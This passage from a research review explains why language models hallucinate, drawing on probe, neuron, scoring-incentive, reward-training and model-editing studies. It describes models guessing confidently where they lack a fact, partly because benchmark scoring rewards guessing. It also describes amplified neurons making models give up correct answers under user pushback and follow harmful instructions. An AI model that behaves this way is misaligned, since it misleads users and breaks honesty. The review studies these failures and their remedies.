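A probe can succeed by picking up anything that tends to accompany correct answers, such as an easy question or a famous subject. A probe that had found a general representation of truth should also work on other tasks. Orgad and colleagues' probes carried over only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two that involve recalling facts. On other tasks they did no better than the model's output scores. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals related to truth and no universal one. Yona and colleagues also cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), who found that probes for truthfulness generalize poorly.

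### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the signal in individual neurons. For each of six models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to separate the two groups using as few neurons as possible. It used at most 0.035% of a model's neurons. On new trivia questions, its accuracy was between 70% and 84%, which was 14 to 20 percentage points higher than that of a classifier using the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a made-up medicine, accuracy reached 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, lower than with random neurons.

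Amplifying these neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, adopt misleading information from the prompt, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues interpret this as over-compliance, a tendency to give people what they ask for even when it conflicts with the truth. If so, the neurons promote answering and don't mark an answer as false.

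The classifiers also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, and post-training had barely changed the neurons' weights, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons arise in pretraining. That makes "over-compliance" an awkward term, since a base model has not yet been trained to follow users' requests.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and again predicted hallucinations from a handful of neurons. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.81 on trivia, but only 0.63 on real search queries.

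Cavus and colleagues' results suggest that the signal is spread over many interchangeable neurons. Of the 22 "hallucination neurons" they examined in Gemma, 19 were closely correlated with neurons the classifier had not selected. Refitting the classifier on resampled data often selected different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three groups of questions. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues did not test compliance, so their results don't contradict Gao and colleagues' results on behavior.

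### Is a hallucinating model hiding something?

Some people describe hallucination as a kind of lying, in which the model registers that its answer is false and gives it anyway. An active feature labeled "deception" would not by itself show this, because such labels come from the text on which a feature is most active and describe only loosely what activates it. The Gemma feature that predicts errors, for example, is also active on news reports that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. A deception feature could similarly be active because a question resembles text about falsehood. To show that the model was lying, researchers would need evidence that it had the right answer available and that suppressing the feature made it give that answer.

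Training models to confess is a more direct test. Yona and colleagues report that Joglekar and colleagues (2025) taught models to confess to intentional safety violations, but that this ability did not transfer to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can't report errors it doesn't represent internally. The failure could also mean that a model represents some of its errors but the training didn't connect that signal to the confession.

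### Errors built on real associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal activity reflects whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and not whether the result is true. Their illustration is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" has used a real association to produce a false statement. (The paper itself gives "studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct completion, although Obama taught there and studied elsewhere.)

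Cheang and colleagues asked the base models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how far its output probabilities shifted. They called an error an associated hallucination if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, meaning the error depended heavily on the name, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

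This definition guarantees some resemblance between associated hallucinations and correct answers, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge for their results on attention. They therefore also measured properties that they had not used to sort the answers. In Llama's middle layers, the vectors for the person's name were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated ones. By layer 25, the vectors at the end of the prompt had an average similarity to one another of about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, where 1 means the same direction. The average was about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations, because those vectors depended more on the wording that the questions shared and less on the name.

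Cheang and colleagues then tested several ways of telling errors from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for each. The first three methods are probes, and the last two use only the probability of the answer and how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Method | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
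| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed had the same weakness. It scored about 0.84 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 on associated ones.

Refusal tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it would get wrong, ran into the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, which was no more than the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated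 hallucinations instead, the model still refused only 33% of the questions that had led to them.

The paper's data support a narrower claim than its original title from October 2025, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated hallucinations, which the probes detected well. Even for associated hallucinations, the best probe did better than chance. But associated hallucinations made up a larger share of the errors about famous people, whom users are more likely to ask about. For the least-viewed subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. For the most-viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations made up nearly three in ten errors.

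Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks like an associated hallucination, since it links him to a famous paper in his field. If so, the circuit in Haiku and the probes in Llama share a weakness, because both respond to whether the model has something to recall about the subject.

In an unassociated hallucination, the model lacks the fact and spreads its probability over many possible answers, as the prediction account implies, and its internal activity reflects the gap. The representation account fits associated hallucinations better, because the model retrieves a stored link that doesn't answer the question, and little in its activity marks the result as false. If a model's activity reflects a gap and it still answers, it must be failing to act on that signal, which suggests a problem in its later training.

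### More knowledge or better awareness of its limits

Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more factual mainly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that improving this ability may be fundamentally difficult, at least if the aim is to eliminate errors without losing many correct answers.

Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to withhold. Kadavath and colleagues' result on calibration is therefore compatible with poor discrimination.

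Yona and colleagues report that the AUROC of confidence signals on realistic factual questions usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5% also removed 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They call this loss the utility tax and argue that developers are often unwilling to accept it.

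They also compare models on SimpleQA Verified, where most of the leading models rarely refused and made many errors, while those with fewer errors withheld many correct answers. None combined high accuracy with few errors. This supports the claim that the models discriminated poorly between correct and incorrect answers, but a comparison at one moment can't show where earlier improvements came from. Several of the AUROC figures also come from old models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

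A fair test would track awareness across successive models with a measure that doesn't improve just because a model answers more questions correctly. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe such a measure, the ratio meta-d′/d′, which psychologists use for people. d′ measures how well someone performs the task, and meta-d′ measures how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If Yona and colleagues are right, d′ should have risen across generations of models while the ratio changed little. Liu, Gani and colleagues also find that researchers still disagree about whether models can assess themselves at all, partly because they define the ability differently.

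Others object that models may represent the truth internally and that researchers only need better probes to find it. Yona and colleagues reply that this assumes a single representation of truth covering even the rarest facts, which is doubtful because probes generalize poorly. Cheang and colleagues' results support the reply for associated hallucinations but not for unassociated ones, where probes already get close to the 0.95 that would make the utility tax small.

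### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose a goal that avoids the choice between answering and abstaining. A model shows faithful uncertainty if its stated confidence matches how consistently it would answer. "I am confident" should mean that it would probably give the same answer again, and "I'm not sure" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. The model needs to detect only how firmly it favors an answer, which depends entirely on its own weights, and not whether the answer is true. They argue that the goal is therefore achievable in principle, although current models are far from it.

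DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so a model that expressed its uncertainty faithfully would have hedged, perhaps by offering a date as a guess. If a model's answers are right 60% of the time, hedging lets the user keep the correct ones, with a warning attached, while declining to answer would withhold them all. A common objection is that people prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge narrowly, for example by flagging one date in a long response.

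Faithful uncertainty wouldn't prevent confident errors. If a model consistently answers that Obama was born in Chicago, faithfulness would have it give that answer without hedging. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and say that only expanding the model's knowledge can fix them. That seems too narrow, because Simhi and colleagues found high-certainty errors on questions that the same model could answer correctly when they were asked in another form. For those errors, the fix is more reliable recall of knowledge the model already has.

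Faithful uncertainty is also hard to teach. Training examples stay fixed while what a model has stored changes, so an example that says "I don't know" can teach the model to doubt a fact it has stored. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a subject is obscure, without using any information about its own state. Ordinary tests could easily miss this. In Cheang and colleagues' data, page views alone detected Llama's unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.87, close to the best probe's 0.93. A better test would use equally obscure subjects and check whether the model hedges only on the ones it can't answer questions about.

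## Why a trained assistant guesses instead of abstaining

A model's internal activity often reflects that it lacks a fact, yet the assistant answers anyway. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know or asked for more context. The incentive account attributes such answers to how developers score their models.

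### When a guess pays

Suppose a user asks which bassist helped to form the band Love and Money, and the model's best answer, Bobby Paterson, has a 60% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, answering scores 0.6 points on average and abstaining scores zero. Answering would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when only correct answers earn a point, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever information the model has. Their proof assumes that every question has at least one answer the grader would accept, so some answer always has a chance of earning the point.

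Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is more than an abstention earns only if

p > L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 therefore gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With a penalty of 1, naming Paterson earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. With a penalty of 3, naming Paterson earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain.

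A small penalty for wrong answers is enough to deter blind guesses. For a random guess at a birthday, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice. Larger penalties matter when the model has some reason to favor an answer, and it then needs a fairly good estimate of its chance of being right.

A tester can produce the same thresholds by rewarding abstentions instead of penalizing errors. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer is equivalent to a 3-point penalty for errors, because one scale is a shifted and stretched version of the other.

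### How tests treat "I don't know"

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above abstaining, and abstaining above a wrong answer. Right-or-wrong scoring gives abstaining the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used by influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty.

Even WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, may favor guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score lower than an invented answer.

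Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, gives no credit for abstaining but separately reports calibration, or how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

Developers compare training data, algorithms and finished models by their test scores, and tend to keep whatever scores best. Many also use right-or-wrong scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that scoring without penalizing wrong answers encourages both models and the labs that train them to attempt every question. It considers this harmful for factual questions but not for every task, since an attempt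 that might fail can still be useful in programming.

### One model, two instructions

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of them correctly, got 76.8% wrong and abstained on 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors as GPT-5-mini.

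Kalai and colleagues then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its correct answers rose to 21.8%, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini had the same weights both times, so neither its pretraining nor its stored knowledge can explain why it made nearly four times as many errors.

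The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini had been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Without the instruction, about 43% of the answers it gave were correct. The instruction made it answer nearly all the remaining questions, about 62% of the total, but raised the share of all questions it got right by only 5.8 percentage points. If it did about as well as before on the questions it had already been answering, roughly 9% of the extra answers were correct. The model must have been using some sign of which answers were unreliable, and a one-sentence instruction was enough to make it stop.

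### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty for errors suits every situation, because an invented meaning for an acronym does little harm compared with an invented weight limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open-rubric questions, which include the scoring for correct answers, errors and abstentions. Students taking an exam usually have this information and use it to decide whether to guess.

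Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method is a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran all the SimpleQA questions on four leading models of 2025, with and without this check.

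Each cell in the table gives the result without the check, then with it. For the shares of correct and wrong answers, the prompt did not mention scoring. For the score in the last column, the prompt offered half credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

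| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. It cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about 30 percentage points and its right answers by about 7. When the penalty was stated, all four models scored higher with the check.

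The check helps when errors are penalized, even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. When Kalai and colleagues subtracted a point for each error without telling the models, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty also gives the model a chance to adjust. Without the check, doing so raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

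When the stated penalty is zero, Kalai and colleagues replace the consistency check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. This procedure raised scores by only 0.01 to 0.02, and it doesn't reduce guessing. They still present the improvement as evidence that open rubrics favor the method at every penalty.

The models still guessed too often when the prompt stated the scoring rule. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of a model's answers were right. Right-or-wrong scoring at the time of answering therefore can't fully explain the guessing. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or training may have left them with a habit of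 answering that an instruction only partly overrides. This experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it changed the prompts but not the training.

Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylized. They used each model's default settings and did not equalize costs, so the table is not a fair ranking of the models. They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, which makes ordinary questions more realistic than open-rubric ones. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining also leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1847".

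### Training with a different reward

If right-or-wrong rewards teach models to guess, changing the reward should change the behavior. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, in two ways. One version received the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other had to state its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1, and received

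reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward peaks at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. At p = 0.6, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.2. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Rewarding calibration alone would not have this effect, because a model could then earn the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence.

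Damani and colleagues trained both versions on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from two paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary ones from two thirds of the prompts. They then tested the models on similar questions and on six other datasets, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Calibration error here is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

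| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the other datasets, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than in the base model, which is consistent with the incentive account. The trained model's stated confidence seems to have been near 100% on every question. Its average Brier score was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere, almost exactly matching its share of wrong answers in each case, as it would if the model always gave 100% confidence.

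The reward affected calibration much more than the prompt did. When the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward was asked to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

But the confidence reward did not reduce false answers on HotpotQA, where 37.9% were wrong, compared with 37.0% under the ordinary reward. The reward gives no credit for abstaining, so the model still answers and gives low confidence scores to the answers it is likely to get wrong. This is an improvement if "hallucination" means a confident error, but not if it means any plausible falsehood. A developer could also withhold all answers below some level of confidence.

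Withholding uncertain answers would also withhold many correct ones. On the other datasets, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68. That was up from 0.50 with the ordinary reward, but slightly below the 0.71 at which Yona and colleagues' simulated model lost half of its correct answers. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Better incentives made the model's stated confidence more informative but did not give it a reliable way to tell which answers were right.

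In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for the faithful uncertainty that Yona and colleagues recommend. The model writes a confidence score for each sentence, and the reward is higher if the score matches how consistently the model gives that answer across repeated attempts. Smaller parts of the reward depend on correctness and ordinary calibration. The model also predicts how well its scores will match its consistency. Among responses with above-average matches, training gives extra weight to those where this prediction was accurate.

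They trained on only 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested on ten datasets, measuring faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and accuracy from 31% to 41%. For Qwen3-8B, faithfulness rose from 0.54 to 0.83 and accuracy from 55% to 57%. Without the extra weighting, the same training raised Llama's faithfulness to 0.77 and lowered Qwen's to 0.51. With prompts designed to improve faithfulness, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, although both were much more accurate than the two trained models.

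Llama's gain in accuracy shouldn't be credited to the self-predictions, since training without the extra weighting had already brought accuracy to 40%. The trained model still got 59% of the questions wrong or left them unanswered. Like the confidence reward, this method mainly teaches a model to qualify its answers.

Both experiments support the claim that rewards shape how a model expresses uncertainty, and they show that accuracy need not fall much. Neither experiment rewarded a model for abstaining, so they don't test the threshold rule. They also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and can't show why a particular commercial assistant guesses.

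### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a test of 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy and released the result as *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model guessed when it couldn't produce the right answer. The Gemini and Claude figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the GPT figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

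| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is the share of the questions it didn't answer correctly to which it gave a wrong answer, so a model with a high rate can still give few wrong answers overall. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate must also be between 50% and 65%. A weaker model that was right on 20% of the questions and had a rate of only 30% would give wrong answers to 24%, twice as many as Fable.

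A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. A program that always abstained would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues had explained for OpenAI a year earlier why small models can do well on this measure. A model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be. But Gemini 4 Carbon also had the highest net score of any model when it came out, so it did not get its low rate by refusing nearly everything.

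Guessing has become less common in some product lines. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the revised test, so it doesn't show that guessing increased again. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list in April 2026 was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20.

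Scoring changed over the same period, in the direction that Kalai and colleagues recommend. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis began to count factual recall without guessing in its main ranking of models (*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*), so guessing less can now improve a model's position. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. The timing fits the incentive account, but developers changed much else about their models in those months, and GPT-5.6 Sol still guessed 92% of the time well after the ranking changed.

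### What the spread implies for the prediction account

All these assistants began as models trained to predict text, but they make up answers at rates from 4% to 59%. That range would be very surprising if that training determined the rate.

The range alone doesn't prove that post-training is responsible, because the models also differ in pretraining data and size. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, the ones it failed to answer correctly. A model that has learned most of the easy facts may guess more often because related facts mislead it on the questions that remain.

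Comparisons within one model avoid these problems. GPT-5-mini's errors rose from 21% to 77% of all questions when it was prompted to guess. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high reasoning effort, but Artificial Analysis reports 4% at medium effort. Pretraining was the same in each pair, so something after pretraining must be able to greatly change how much a model guesses.

The prediction account therefore can't explain by itself whether an assistant will answer. A defender could reply that "I don't know" is also predicted text, and that post-training merely made it more probable. That is true, but it concedes that a text predictor can abstain, and leaves the choice between abstaining and guessing to be explained by something else. (Ackermann and Emanuilov object in *Incentives or Ontology?* that the fault lies in the architecture and that better incentives can't remove it.)

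The differences between models are also hard to explain by test incentives alone. Developers compete on largely the same public tests, yet their models behave very differently. On SimpleQA, with no mention of scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on about 1%. Developers may value accuracy differently, or train with different rewards that outsiders can't see. Public scoring gives them a reason to build models that guess, but some evidently accept fewer correct answers in exchange for fewer errors.

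Incentives also cannot prevent errors when a model has no indication that it is wrong. If stored associations lead it to assign a 95% probability to Chicago as Obama's birthplace, it will give that answer even with a 9-point penalty for being wrong.

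## What repairs to memory and retrieval reveal about the cause

Fixing an error that a model makes with high confidence requires changing what the model stores, how it uses what it stores, or what it can look up. A successful repair often doesn't confirm the diagnosis that prompted it. Suppose an engineer writes Adam Kalai's birthday into DeepSeek-V3's weights, and the model then gives the right date. The edit would have worked whether the date had been missing, wrong, or stored in a form that the model couldn't retrieve when asked that question.

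### Editing one fact

ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, treats one of an MLP's weight matrices as a lookup table that maps a vector for a subject to a vector for its properties. ROME makes a small change to the matrix so that the chosen subject produces a different output, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

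In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, ROME by default edits layer 6 of 28, because causal tracing showed large effects around there on average. If editing works by replacing a fact where the model stores it, an edit should work best at the layer where tracing locates that particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They scored each edit by

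rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means the edit raised that probability all the way to 1.

Edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average, but they did slightly worse on facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

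ROME averaged above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, which fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that several sets of layers can produce the same fact. Hase and colleagues still think tracing gives useful information about where a model carries a fact while it runs, but they treat where best to intervene as a separate question.

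Tracing can also give different locations for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts rather than layers, so even LLaDA's high correlation doesn't contradict their result.

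### What an edit leaves behind

Editing corrects real errors much less often than early tests suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. On average, the edited model got 38.5% of them right, compared with about 96% in earlier work. With ROME, it got 58.5% right. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer's tokens as it generated its answer and cut off its output at the correct answer's length, which hid many mistakes. After 1,000 successive edits, average success fell to about 10%. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) also found mostly limited performance on more than 6,000 real hallucinations.

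Even a successful edit may not replace the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied edits such as making a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They looked for a single set of weights they could switch off to undo many edits. They trained this "mask" on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others.

In GPT-2 XL, a trained mask that switched off 10% of the weights in the layer ROME had edited made the model prefer the original answer again for 82% of the edits not used to train it. Across three models and both editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. Training pushed the mask toward restoring original answers, but it couldn't have memorized answers for new subjects. The test facts involved the same ten kinds of relation as the training facts, so the mask might do worse on other kinds.

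Holmov and colleagues found that an edit sends an unusually strong signal into the later layers. Attention there concentrates on this signal, which suppresses the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, while the new answers averaged 0.87 after ROME. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Suppression would also explain why edits often fail to change related facts.

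*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) likewise attributes much of model editing's success to shortcuts. A model edited to answer a question with "English" shouldn't give the same answer when the question is negated, but edited models often did.

For these reasons, editing is a poor test of why a model was originally wrong. Editing does show that a model can store one answer and give another with high probability, as proposed in the representation account. But researchers created that conflict deliberately, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such conflicts.

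### Telling real packages from invented ones

Some edits target a general distinction instead of a single fact. When asked for Python packages to work with weather-forecasting tools, Llama 3.1 8B recommended two real ones, cffi and iris, but also ecmwfr and pyeawr, which don't exist. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* that the model distinguishes poorly between real and invented names. Their method, BOUND, finds the five weight matrices that most affect this distinction and adds small trainable adjustments to them. Training raises the probability of real names, lowers that of invented ones, and discourages other changes.

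Researchers edited three models using 50 prompts at a time, chosen because the model often invented software packages in response. On new prompts of the same kind, the share of recommended packages that didn't exist fell from 44% to 15%. It fell by 34% when the models wrote installation commands, but by only 13% when they wrote code.

Fifty prompts can't contain all the names needed for hundreds of other prompts, so the edited models must have relied partly on something they had already stored. But this may not have been a record of which packages exist. The study counted any existing package as valid, even one useless for the task, so a model could improve just by recommending popular packages more often.

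ROME, which wasn't designed for this task, cut the share of Llama's answers containing an invented package from 83% to 16% on the prompts used for editing. This lower hallucination rate is misleading because the model had mostly stopped recommending packages. The share of its answers containing at least one real package fell from 82% to 1%.

The exact location of the edit again had a limited effect. When Liu and colleagues applied BOUND to randomly chosen matrices, they got roughly three quarters of the improvement they got with the selected ones. About 22% of the recommended packages were still invented with random matrices, compared with 15% with the selected ones.

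### Steering a model toward the truth

Some researchers have used the success of steering to argue that they have found where a model represents truth. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this argument in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They began by repeating an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, a small model with 1,024 attention heads (units that copy information between tokens). They used probes to find the 16 heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model more truthful on questions about common misconceptions, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

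This is weaker evidence than it seems that the 16 heads are special. When Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit at each location, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both roughly matched training all the heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time, and five worked just as well alone. The original vector may have worked so much better at the selected heads because it came from the same activity that the probes had used to pick them.

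So editing part of a model can make it more truthful even if that part has no special connection with truth. The same doubt applies to any claim that a few neurons cause hallucinations if it is based on the fact that changing them changes how often the model hallucinates.

### Detecting invented names as a model writes

Probes can also flag likely hallucinations as a model writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained them to score every token. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the training labels by searching the web and marking the names, dates and citations in long answers as supported or not. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and one whose training also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning,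 reached 0.71.

The labels contained errors. In a test with deliberately inserted falsehoods, the labeling system flagged 81% of them but also 16% of the unchanged items. These errors limit how accurate a probe trained on the labels can be, or appear to be.

Obeso and colleagues then used the detector to make models abstain on SimpleQA. Stopping an answer when a token's score got too high made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers, a loss close to the one in Yona and colleagues' simulation.

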